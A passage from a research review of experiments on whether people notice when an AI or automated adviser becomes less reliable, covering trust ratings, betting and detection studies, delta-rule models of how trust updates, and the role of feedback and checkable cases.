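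Average trust was 3.03 with a severe error and 3.27 with a mild one. It was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Every group that saw an error had seen the AI classify 13 of 14 images correctly, so its accuracy can't explain these differences. The evidence for a combined effect of timing and severity is weaker than it looks from these averages. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the effect of timing was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) and its interaction with severity was not (p = 0.08). All the significant differences between individual conditions were in the military role.

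One error in 14 is no sign of decline in a classifier that is right nine times in ten. If users reported a failing model each time they saw one alarming error, most of their reports would be false alarms. The experiment can't show how long such a reaction lasts, because participants who saw the error at the end gave their rating immediately afterwards. Some participants who saw an early error in the social-media role wrote that the correct answers after it had convinced them to trust the classifier.

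### Belief and use come apart

The slider judgements and the decisions to accept advice did not always change together. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted the computer's classification more often when they thought it more reliable than themselves. A person can therefore notice a large decline and sensibly go on accepting the advice. If she thinks the computer's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%, she should still accept its advice if she thinks she is right only half the time on her own, but not if she rates her own accuracy at 80%.

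Experiencing low reliability also made people's estimates of reliability diverge from their acceptance. In the experiment that ended at 75%, acceptance among people who had started with the less reliable computer followed its true reliability more closely than their stated estimates did. Researchers who recorded only the estimates would have judged these people worse at adapting than researchers who recorded only acceptance.

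### Trust that stays low after the model recovers

After a phase of low reliability, participants in Hutchinson and colleagues' study gave lower estimates in later phases when the computer was working well again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar after-effect from a much shorter failure.

In one experiment, participants saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and its stated confidence in each. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Participants decided whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the AI was right and how much they had won or lost. In normal operation, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong.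 After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%. The remaining 45 questions were normal.

Participants could notice the failure from a run of errors or, sooner, from the stated confidence. At 70% accuracy, five errors in a row would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 sets of five answers. In normal operation, answers with at least 70% confidence were never wrong, so a single such error was enough to show an attentive person that high confidence no longer guaranteed a correct answer.

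This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no faulty answers. The first group also judged the AI correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%. Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows what happened after the faulty answers ended.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Total winnings from question 19 |
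|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

Bets stopped falling after about five faulty answers, but winnings kept shrinking. People who had seen five later recovered almost all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, doing so 90% of the time compared with 92% for the control group, yet they still bet 1.5 cents less on each question. Small differences between rows are probably noise, since people who saw three faulty answers won slightly more than those who saw one.

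When only maths answers or only trivia answers were confidently wrong, bets also fell on the other kind of question, by 0.53 cents compared with 0.94 cents on the affected kind. Correct answers given with very low confidence reduced bets less than confidently wrong answers did, but average winnings per question still fell from 5.2 to 4.2 cents, compared with 4.0 cents after confidently wrong answers.

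The average session took under seven minutes, so "long-lasting" here means dozens of questions. Over that span, low trust was a poor indicator of how well the AI was working at the time. An operator who surveyed users after repairing a model could likewise find low trust left over from the old failure and mistake it for a sign of a new one.

### A spell of bad advice without the answers

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, withheld most of the outcome information. In four small experiments, two in a laboratory and two online, 131 people either classified abstract shapes or judged whether images were photographs or AI-made fakes. They classified 216 items alone, then classified the same items in a second session with advice from a supposed AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 items, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, and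 90% again for the last 72.

Participants who learned the shape rules were told during practice whether their answers were right, but the described procedure includes no feedback on cases where the AI gave advice. The researchers told everyone that the AI had done very well in a validation test and might make some errors, but they did not tell anyone that its advice would get worse. They also told half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

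The main clue left was disagreement between the advice and the participant's own view, which was a weak clue because people were not very good at the task. Without advice, they averaged d′ = 0.95, where d′ measures how well someone's answers separate the two categories and 0 is guessing. That is about 68% correct for someone with no preference for either category. A participant whose errors were independent of the AI's would disagree with it on about 36% of items when it was 90% accurate, 41% at 75%, and 52% at 45%. The first drop, from 90% to 75%, would add only one or two disagreements in a block of 24 items.

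The trust ratings partly fit this rough calculation, because they did not change substantially after the first drop, to 75%, but did after the further drops. The direction of the change is less certain. The results section and the conclusion report that trust fell and distrust rose, but the abstract reports the opposite. The printed regression doesn't confirm the fall, since its positive coefficient for trust would normally mean a rise. Until someone resolves this conflict, the study is weak evidence that people lose trust in advice that is getting worse when they aren't given the answers.

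The effect on performance is clearer. With advice, average d′ was 2.0 before the bad phase, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. Participants' answers matched 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Someone working alone at 68% accuracy would match about 68% of the correct advice and 32% of the wrong advice, so the advice moved people towards its answer whether it was right or wrong. Asking participants to be cautious made little difference. Those who were asked matched 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the others, and gained slightly less from correct advice. A general warning that an AI can err applies equally before, during and after a decline, so it doesn't help people tell when to stop relying on the AI.

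Once the advice improved, participants benefited from it as much as before, although their trust and distrust ratings did not return to their earlier levels. They did not need to notice the recovery to benefit, because anyone who keeps using advice to the same extent will do better or worse as its quality changes.

### How an estimate can follow a moving target

A simple formula from the psychology of learning describes much of this behaviour. Under the delta rule, a person holds one estimate of the adviser's reliability and corrects it after each outcome by a fixed fraction of the error:

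new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 90% and a = 0.05, a correct recommendation raises the estimate by 0.5 points and a wrong one lowers it by 4.5. The estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes in which each counts for 5% less than the one after it, so the rule produces a recency effect.

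Suppose reliability suddenly drops from 90% to 50%, and the person's estimate was accurate before. Each new outcome removes 5% of the remaining gap on average. After 20 scored cases the estimate is still too high by

40 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 14 points

An average that gives all past outcomes equal weight adapts more slowly. After 40 cases at 90% and 20 at 50%, it would be about 77%, or 27 points too high. After 1,000 cases at 90% and the same 20 at 50%, it would be about 89%.

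A higher learning rate closes the gap faster but makes the estimate less steady. While reliability stays at 90%, chance alone gives an estimate with a = 0.05 a standard deviation of about 5 points. With a = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 13 points. Setting an alarm threshold involves a similar trade-off between speed and steadiness.

In a two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. She reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed, and then she reports the fast one. With illustrative learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3 and a threshold of 20 points, the average gap between the estimates passes the threshold on the third case after the fall from 90% to 50%, and the reported estimate drops from about 86% to 64%. By the fourteenth case the gap is back below the threshold, so she returns to reporting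 the slow estimate, although it is still 19 points too high.

Cognitive scientists later fitted eight models to the slider judgements of 240 people in Hutchinson and colleagues' two experiments and the experiment that ended at 75%. They scored each model on how closely it fitted the judgements, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel rule came first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other, where one unusual participant had changed the result. The ordinary delta rule also did well, but no single learning rate could reproduce both the strong reaction to the latest outcome and the slow adjustment to each new level of reliability.

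Participants differed widely, which the group result does not show. For 83% of them, one of the models clearly fitted better than the others. Among these participants, one of the two delta rules was best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. A model in which people recall one or a few past outcomes, usually recent ones, and judge by those was best for up to 43%. A model that weights all past outcomes equally was best for at most 9%.

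For between 7% and 47% of participants, the best-fitting model included no learning, and this was especially common in the condition with the fall to 70%. These participants' judgements showed no systematic response to the outcomes, even though they saw every correct answer and an ideal observer would have detected the fall within the 40 vessels. Some may not have tried, since volunteers working for course credit have less reason to track a model's accuracy than a nurse whose patients depend on it. But a nurse also has other work to do, while these participants had only one task.

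Another 9% to 37% fitted a model summarised as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", in which a person keeps the same estimate until the outcomes contradict it strongly enough. She then works out when the change happened and makes a new estimate from the cases since. Only this model includes a step that resembles noticing a decline. The share who fitted it may depend partly on the slider. In other studies the slider stayed at the last answer, which made it easier to leave an estimate alone and may have encouraged step-like judgements.

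Delta rules don't fully explain the results of Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game either. A simple delta rule with a = 0.05 would lower an estimate of 70% to 54% after five wrong answers, then return it to within two points of 70% after 45 normal questions, but the actual bets stayed low. Bets also depend on how people interpret the AI's stated confidence and how willing they are to risk money, and the rule includes neither factor.

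### Slow declines and scarce outcomes in the same model

With the delta rule, we can separate the effect of how fast a decline happens from the effect of how many outcomes people see. Comparisons between laboratories and workplaces usually mix up the two. The results below are derived from the formula with a = 0.05, not from experiments, and the ship-classification experiments lasted at most 160 cases.

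Suppose the same 40-point fall is spread evenly over 2,000 cases. Reliability then drops by 0.02 points per case. If the person sees every outcome, her estimate settles at a distance behind the truth where each correction matches each new drop:

0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05 ≈ 0.4 points

Now suppose she learns only every fiftieth outcome. Reliability drops by a full point between one known outcome and the next, and she has just 40 chances to correct her estimate during the whole decline. At the end it is too high by

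1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 17 points

The table sets these results beside a sudden fall.

| Average overestimate | Every outcome known | One outcome in 50 known |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases after a sudden fall | 14 points | 40 points |
| 2,000 cases after a sudden fall | 0 points | 5 points |
| At the end of an even fall over 2,000 cases | 0.4 points | 17 points |

Total misplaced trust is the sum of the overestimates over all cases until the estimate catches up. If every outcome is known, this total is 40 × 0.95/0.05 = 760 points for both the sudden and the slow decline, but the slow decline spreads it over more cases, with smaller overestimates in each. If only one outcome in 50 is known, both totals are about 50 times larger. In this model, scarce outcomes therefore harm trust calibration far more than the slowness of a decline does.

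The two-kernel rule would not necessarily help. With the illustrative settings used earlier, the average gap between the fast and slow estimates reaches at most about 14 points during the slow decline with scarce outcomes, below the 20-point threshold, though a chance run of errors could widen it. A person could also use a higher learning rate when outcomes are rare, but each outcome would then move her estimate a long way. These figures assume that she updates her estimate after every available outcome and that those outcomes are a fair sample, so they don't apply to people who have stopped updating.

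People can also estimate a model's accuracy correctly without noticing that it has changed. During the slow decline with every outcome known, the estimate falls by an average of one point every 50 cases, while a single wrong call moves it by as much as 4.5 points. The ordinary delta rule keeps no record of earlier estimates, so it never compares them with the current one. A nurse who learned this way could correctly believe that the model is right about half the time without ever realising that it was once right nine times in ten. She would treat its flags with suitable caution but would have no decline to report to the data team. Accurate trust ratings therefore don't show that people have noticed a change, so researchers have to ask about the change itself.

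## Experiments with small or stepwise declines

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analyse an experiment in which people were asked to report when their adviser became less reliable. The declines in reliability were much smaller than those in the chess and ship-classification tasks.

Sixty people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches in 12 scenarios each. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In the 100 formal trials that followed, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. The aid's errors were all false alarms in half the scenarios and all missed scratches in the other half. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when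 they first judged that the aid had become permanently less reliable.

Tan and colleagues do not state on which trial the drop began, but they define the loss relative to the training phase, which implies that reliability was lower from the first formal trial. The decline, though small and unannounced, was therefore abrupt. A participant could look for it by comparing the whole formal phase with the training phase, whereas in a slow decline she would also have to work out when it started. The paper describes no feedback, though participants could judge each screen for themselves. They also knew a decline was possible, because watching for one was part of their task.

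### From button presses to a threshold

A psychometric function is a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability that a person responds to it. Hearing researchers use such curves to find the faintest tone that people can reliably detect. Here the stimulus is the loss of reliability in percentage points, and the response is having pressed the button by a given trial. Writing p for the probability of that response, Tan and colleagues fitted

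ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × loss

The value of a determines how often people report a failure when nothing has been lost, and b determines how steeply reports increase with the loss. Both depend on the aid's starting reliability and on how many trials have passed. The probability is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the loss at which an average participant is as likely as not to have reported a failure is

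threshold = −a / b

After 100 trials, a is −0.788 and b is 0.312 for an aid that started at 75%, which gives a threshold of 2.5 points. For an aid that started at 90%, a is −2.359 and b is 0.514, which gives a threshold of 4.6 points. After only 20 trials, the thresholds are about 18 and 16 points. These two figures are extrapolations, because nobody in the experiment saw a loss of more than 10 points, and they show little more than that few people had pressed the button by then. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials.

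The published coefficients also give the probability that an average participant had reported a failure by each point.

| Starting reliability | Loss | By trial 20 | By trial 60 | By trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |

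### Why a lower threshold is not better detection

The average participant falsely reported a failure in about 31% of the scenarios with a 75% reliable aid and 9% of those with a 90% reliable one. These estimates are considerably uncertain, with 95% intervals of 20% to 45% for the less reliable aid and 5% to 15% for the more reliable one.

These rates are for a participant with average readiness to press the button, and readiness varied a great deal. In unchanged scenarios that started at 75%, a person one standard deviation readier than average would have raised a false alarm about 75% of the time under the fitted model, and a person one standard deviation less ready about 6% of the time. Averaging across all levels of readiness gives false-alarm rates of about 38% and 18% for the two aids, higher than the rates for the average participant.

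The threshold depends on both this readiness and the ability to detect a decline. Someone who would press the button in 31% of scenarios with no decline needs only a little more evidence to reach 50%. Someone who pressed it in half of those scenarios would have a threshold of zero, however poorly she detected declines. So the lower threshold for the 75% aid, 2.5 points against 4.6, does not show that people were better at detecting its declines.

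Participants were worse at telling a five-point loss from no loss when the aid started at 75% than when it started at 90%. Converting their reports after 100 trials into d′, which measures how well someone's answers separate two categories, gives about 1.0 for the 75% aid and about 1.5 for the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues also report from the original analysis that participants with the more reliable aid were slower but more accurate.

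Some of this is due to chance. In 100 trials, a 75% reliable aid makes 25 errors on average with a standard deviation of 4.3, while a 90% reliable aid makes 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose a participant reports a failure whenever she counts at least five more errors than she expects. She would raise a false alarm in about 15% of unchanged scenarios with the 75% aid and 7% with the 90% aid, although she is equally cautious with both.

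The rest looks like a difference in caution. Someone who reports the 90% aid whenever it makes 15 or more errors in 100 trials, five more than expected, would report it in 7% of scenarios with no loss, 54% with a five-point loss and 92% with a ten-point loss. The average participant's rates were close to these, at 9%, 55% and 94%. For the 75% aid, the matching limit is about 28 errors, only three more than expected, which gives rates of 28%, 70% and 94%, compared with the participant's 31%, 68% and 91%. Tan and colleagues argue that people who start with a very reliable aid tend to dismiss its early errors as chance, and the larger margin for the 90% aid is consistent with this.

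Tan and colleagues describe the aid's errors only as "partly stochastic", so it is unclear how to judge participants' results. If the errors were independent draws, the average participant did about as well as someone who knew the aid's starting reliability and counted every error. Misses would then come mostly from the small amount of evidence in 100 cases, not from inattention. If the number of errors in each block was fixed, as in Hutchinson and colleagues' ship-classification task, counting errors would separate the scenarios perfectly, and the same results would look poor.

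False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where real declines are probably rarer than in the experiment, which included them in two-thirds of its scenarios. Suppose a model on a ward starts at 90%, and a five-point fall affects one in every 20 stretches of 100 cases. In 1,000 such stretches, a nurse who behaved like the average participant would report about 28 of the 50 real declines and raise about 82 false alarms, so only about a quarter of her reports would be right. She would probably report less often once she learned that declines were rare, but she would then miss more of them.

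Tan and colleagues recommend interfaces and training that lower the threshold for detecting subtle declines. A display could lower it just by making people quicker to press the button, so a test of the display would also need to count false alarms.

### Verdicts after half a dozen cases

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the average participant reached a 50% chance of having reported a drop from 90% to 85% after about 90 trials. People don't always wait that long for evidence, even when their only task is to watch for a change.

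In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 university students watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort coloured objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects correctly. Students pressed a button when they felt they knew this starting level, and the robot's reliability then changed to one of the other levels or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they felt confident about the new level. Finally, they reported whether reliability had gone up or down. At each of these steps they could instead indicate that nothing had changed.

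The conditions favoured detection because the changes were abrupt and large, the students could see whether each object went into the right bin, and three practice trials had shown them a rise, a fall and no change. Yet they answered correctly in only 67% of trials with a 50-point change and 48% with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they wrongly reported a change in 64% of trials, hardly better than guessing among three answers.

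Students typically settled on an answer after five to seven objects. Neither the size nor the direction of the change clearly affected how soon they responded. The median time to the first response was 16 seconds when reliability stayed the same and 15 seconds when it fell, so a fast response was no sign that a student had detected a change. Students who took longer to decide tended to be right more often, but this is a correlation among only 20 people and doesn't show that waiting would have helped the others.

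Furuya and colleagues argue that their students did worse than basic probability would predict. They calculate that when a robot's success rate falls from 75% to 50%, a person who counted successes over seven objects would spot the fall 94% of the time, compared with 54% for the students. This benchmark overstates how well counting works, because it treats five or fewer successes as a fall, and a robot still at 75% has five or fewer in more than half of all sets of seven.

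A fairer rule would report a fall after four or fewer successes. It would be right 77% of the time after a fall to 50% and 76% of the time when the robot stayed at 75%. The students were right 54% and 40% of the time, so the small number of observations explains only part of their errors. Some of the other errors may have occurred because the students had to learn the starting level by watching the robot, and nobody recorded how long they watched before saying that they knew it. Unsure students may also have guessed that reliability had changed because it did change in most trials.

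Tan and colleagues' experiment and the one with these students both suggest that telling people to look out for a decline also leads to false alarms, especially if they answer after a handful of cases. A hospital manager may therefore not get useful reports just by giving nurses that instruction.

### When trust falls for an improving aid

Neither experiment tested a gradual decline. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada came closer by lowering an aid's reliability in steps. Online volunteers played a geologist judging soil by its colour. On each trial they saw the aid's recommendation, then a grid of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds, and had to say which colour covered more of the grid. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard.

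For 45 participants, the aid's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, from 100% in the first block to 50% in the sixth. For another 53, it rose from 50% to 100% in the same steps. Participants received no feedback on their own answers or the aid's. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

The researchers told participants that the aid's accuracy could vary with conditions at different sites, and they announced a move to a new site before each block. They did not say that the accuracy had changed, or in which direction. But each real drop in accuracy came when the announced move had given participants a reason to reconsider the aid. Users of a slowly ageing model on a ward would not get such a prompt.

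Without feedback, participants had to rely on disagreements between the aid and their own judgment of the images. Suppose a person would be right on 70% of the images alone and her errors are independent of the aid's. She would disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of images and with a 90% reliable one on 34%. Each ten-point step therefore adds only two disagreements in a block of 50, while the standard deviation from chance is about three. By the last block she would have ten more disagreements than in the first, which she could notice if she still remembered the first block. In practice the clue was probably weaker, because people saw the recommendation before the image and it may have influenced what they saw.

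Trust in the aid that got worse rose slightly during the first block, then fell after a delay. Trust also fell steadily in the group whose aid improved, and did not recover even in the last block, when that aid made no mistakes. The fall in the first group therefore does not by itself show that people gradually noticed the decline.

A fall in trust is therefore poor evidence that anyone noticed a fall in reliability. The pattern of trust over the six blocks differed between the groups (p = 0.006), so participants were responding to something about the aid's quality. But they may have responded to how good the aid seemed at the time, or to a bad first impression, without detecting any change. The study had no group with constant reliability to show how trust changes when reliability does not, and participants were not asked whether the aid had changed.

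In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Boredom or tiredness can't fully explain why trust fell in the other groups, because this group also completed 300 trials.

### How trust can move against reliability

Part of this pattern could arise because people react more strongly to bad advice than to good advice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured trust after each of 40 trials in an image-recognition task and found that an aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. People lost more trust when a failure led to a wrong final answer, and gained more when the aid succeeded after they had failed on their own.

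Suppose, for illustration, that each failure a person perceives lowers her trust by four points and each success raises it by one. At 80% reliability, the losses and gains balance (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), so she loses trust in a less reliable aid and gains trust in a more reliable one. If an aid's reliability climbs from 50%, she loses trust throughout the first three blocks even though the aid is improving. If it starts at 70%, she loses some trust in the first block and regains it later, roughly as the Dalhousie group did.

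Under the same rule, a small decline that stays above the balance point, such as a fall from 95% to 85%, would slow the growth of trust without reversing it. The Dalhousie team describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues. People used a perfect aid for 30 trials, then completed blocks of trials at 90%, 80% and 70% reliability in random order. Their trust fell steadily only in the 70% block.

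The rule predicts that trust in the aid that started at 50% would rise again at 90% and 100%, but trust did not rise. Perhaps those participants had stopped paying attention to the recommendations, or had learned early that the aid could fail badly. The Dalhousie participants also had no feedback, so they could only guess which recommendations were failures.

Trust also followed the aid's reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability at the task. This may be because confident people were also more accurate, which would make their disagreements with the aid more informative. In the calculation above, someone who is right on 90% of images when working alone would see four extra disagreements for each ten-point drop in the aid's reliability, twice as many as someone who is right on 70%. But a person who is confident and often wrong would blame the aid for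 her own mistakes.

### Does well-calibrated trust protect performance?

In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance. If so, people with better-calibrated trust should make better decisions.

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested this link with an aid whose reliability either rose from 80% to 95% or fell from 95% to 80%, in five-point steps. These steps are half the size of those in the Dalhousie study. According to the Dalhousie team's summary, trust calibration had very little association with task performance or failure detection. Merritt and colleagues did not report trust scores separately for the rising and falling groups, so their results can't show whether people noticed the decline.

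The Dalhousie results support the same conclusion. People whose aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy answered more accurately as it improved, but reported trusting it less. They were evidently still using its advice, at least when unsure. In the group whose aid started at 70%, trust rose as the aid improved, but participants' own accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% even in the last blocks, when the aid was perfect and accepting every recommendation would have given them a score of 100%.

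These results are compatible with Lee and See, because calibration should matter little over the range that Merritt and colleagues tested. A person who would be right 70% of the time alone, and who can't tell which recommendations are wrong, does best by always following the aid, whether it is 95% or 80% reliable. She therefore makes the same decisions and gets the same score whether or not she notices that its reliability has fallen from 95% to 80%.

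Knowing an aid's current accuracy becomes valuable once the aid is less accurate than the person using it. Suppose a nurse would make 80 correct calls in 100 without the ward model, and the model falls from 87 correct calls in 100 to 77. If she doesn't know about the fall, she follows the model and gets 77 right, three fewer than if she had relied on her own judgement. If the model fell to 50, as some of the laboratory advisers did, following it would mean 30 fewer correct calls.

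The view that calibrated trust protects performance is most plausible for large declines and for users who could do the job well alone. For small declines, like those Merritt and colleagues studied, a user's trust can be wrong without much immediate harm to her decisions. But a user who hasn't noticed a small decline can't warn the operator before it becomes large.

### How close the designs come to a silent, gradual decline

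The table compares these experiments with three that used larger losses. "None described" means the published description of the procedure mentions no feedback or warning.

| Experiment | Size of the decline | Time course | Feedback on each case | Warning that reliability might change | Instruction to watch for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues, chess | 80% to 20% | All at once | On the final move only | None described | None described |
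| Hutchinson and colleagues, ships | 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% | All at once, for 40 cases | Yes | No | No, but participants estimated reliability after every case |
| Peters and Scharlau, shapes and images | 90% to 45% | Steps of 15 points, 24 cases apart | None described | Only that the AI might make errors | No, though half were told to be cautious |
| Tan and colleagues, scratches | 5 or 10 points from 75% or 90% | All at once, apparently from the first formal trial | None described, but participants checked each output | Yes, through the task itself | Yes |
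| Furuya and colleagues, robot | 25 or 50 points | All at once | Yes, each result was visible | Yes | Yes |
| Dalhousie team, colours | 100% to 50% | Steps of 10 points, 50 cases apart | No | Yes, with each new site announced | No, but participants rated trust every ten cases |

None of these experiments combines a slow decline with no feedback and no hint that reliability might change. Peters and Scharlau's experiment comes closest on feedback and instructions, but its adviser lost half its accuracy within 72 cases. The Dalhousie aid declined more slowly, by an average of about 0.2 points per case, but that is still 20 times as steep as a fall of ten points per 1,000 cases. An ideal observer who saw every outcome would need about 720 cases to detect that slower fall.

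The gap may exist partly because laboratory sessions are short. The Dalhousie study was among the longer ones, but its 300 trials were too few for even a perfect observer to confirm the slower decline. An experiment on such a decline would have to bring volunteers back for several sessions. It would also need a group whose aid never changes, to count false alarms, and a way for participants to report a change without being prompted to expect one.

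## Experiments on the cues users need

Other experiments add or remove one source of information at a time, such as the true answers or a display of the model's confidence. In most of them, the quality of the model's advice stays constant, so they test whether people can tell a poor model from a good one. People probably need this ability to notice when a good model becomes poor, but it may not be enough, because remembering a long run of good advice could lead them to miss the change.

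### The true answer after each case

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), volunteers answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each volunteer then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was usually a large language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the volunteer, and the researchers recorded how often it changed volunteers' minds.

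In the first experiment, volunteers learned the correct answer after every conversation, and in the second they never did. The two experiments used different people at different times, so the third randomly assigned 420 volunteers to receive the answers or not. It also gave the AI a harder task in the last conversation, where it had to argue against the correct answer that the volunteer had given most confidently. Some volunteers in the third experiment had no conversations and saw only a line stating the AI's recommended answer.

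| Advice in the last case | Correct answers shown? | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, volunteer unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Conversation, volunteer unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Conversation, volunteer confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, volunteer confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |
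| One line, volunteer confident and right | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One line, volunteer confident and right | No | 19% | 16% |

Volunteers who learned the answers relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong. Without the answers, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, since it comes from only 97 people. With a sample of that size, the experiment could also have missed a true advantage of about ten points for the good adviser, but not one close to the 46 points found with feedback. The pattern was the same for the one-line recommendations, which most resemble a flag on a ward screen.

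The design also removed a clue that people normally have, which is how often they disagree with the adviser. The first four questions were two that the volunteer had confidently answered correctly and two that she had confidently answered wrongly, so the adviser contradicted her twice whether it was always right or always wrong. In ordinary work, a person who is usually right would disagree far more often with an adviser that is always wrong than with one that is always right. A nurse who knows her job could therefore spot a bad adviser more easily than these volunteers could, but a ten-point fall in its accuracy would change her rate of disagreement only slightly, as in the soil-colour task.

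The arguments themselves gave the volunteers some evidence of whether the adviser was right. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was arguing for correct answers and 53% if it was arguing for wrong ones. They resisted many of the false arguments, but this did not make them warier in the last conversation. Afterwards, they rated how often the adviser had said something wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 among volunteers whose adviser had always been wrong and 3.0 among those whose adviser had always been right. As in the ship-classification task, stated beliefs and reliance did not change together, but this time it was the beliefs that changed.

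Volunteers' reliance on the adviser started high, and only evidence of errors reduced it. Jones and colleagues had expected volunteers to be wary at first and to gain trust as the adviser proved reliable. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser's success fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, the second experiment found no systematic change across conversations. If people generally start with high trust, their reliance would tend to stay high during a silent decline.

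A fourth experiment gave all participants the answers and compared language models with human advisers. A model that had always been right persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, compared with 55% for a model that had been right half the time. A human adviser's record made little difference, with 51% persuaded by advisers who had always been right and 45% by those who had been right half the time. How people learn to judge human colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to how they learn to judge a model.

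### Cases the user can check herself

Even without feedback, users know the right answer in some cases. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether people use those cases to judge the rest. They asked 300 people whether a simulated AI had named a shape or an animal correctly. Half the items were familiar, such as circles and cats. The other half were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, which participants judged no better than chance. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten, and participants received no feedback.

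Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item if the AI had just been right about a familiar one. The odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high in both tasks, so someone who accepted half of the answers that followed a visible mistake would accept about 62% of those that followed a correct answer.

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. These drops were modest given that the adviser had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong, perhaps because participants could check only half of its answers.

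People can reliably judge a model by the cases they can check only if its errors on those cases rise and fall with its errors on the rest. On the example ward, calm patients are probably the easiest for a nurse to assess. They make up 70 of every 100 patients, and the model still classifies 90% of them correctly after the concept shift. A nurse who judges the model by these patients could keep trusting its flags, even though most of the flags are now wrong.

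### Cases unfamiliar to the model

A model may do worse on kinds of case that were missing from its training data. Users could compensate if they recognised such cases and relied on the model less for them. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied how people handle these cases in three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

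The researchers trained the models for the first two tasks only on defendants older than their mid-twenties, and the model for the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters. About 1,300 people took part in each task, and each judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten from the excluded group. The table gives the accuracy of people without AI help and of the model alone.

| Task | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: model |
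|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

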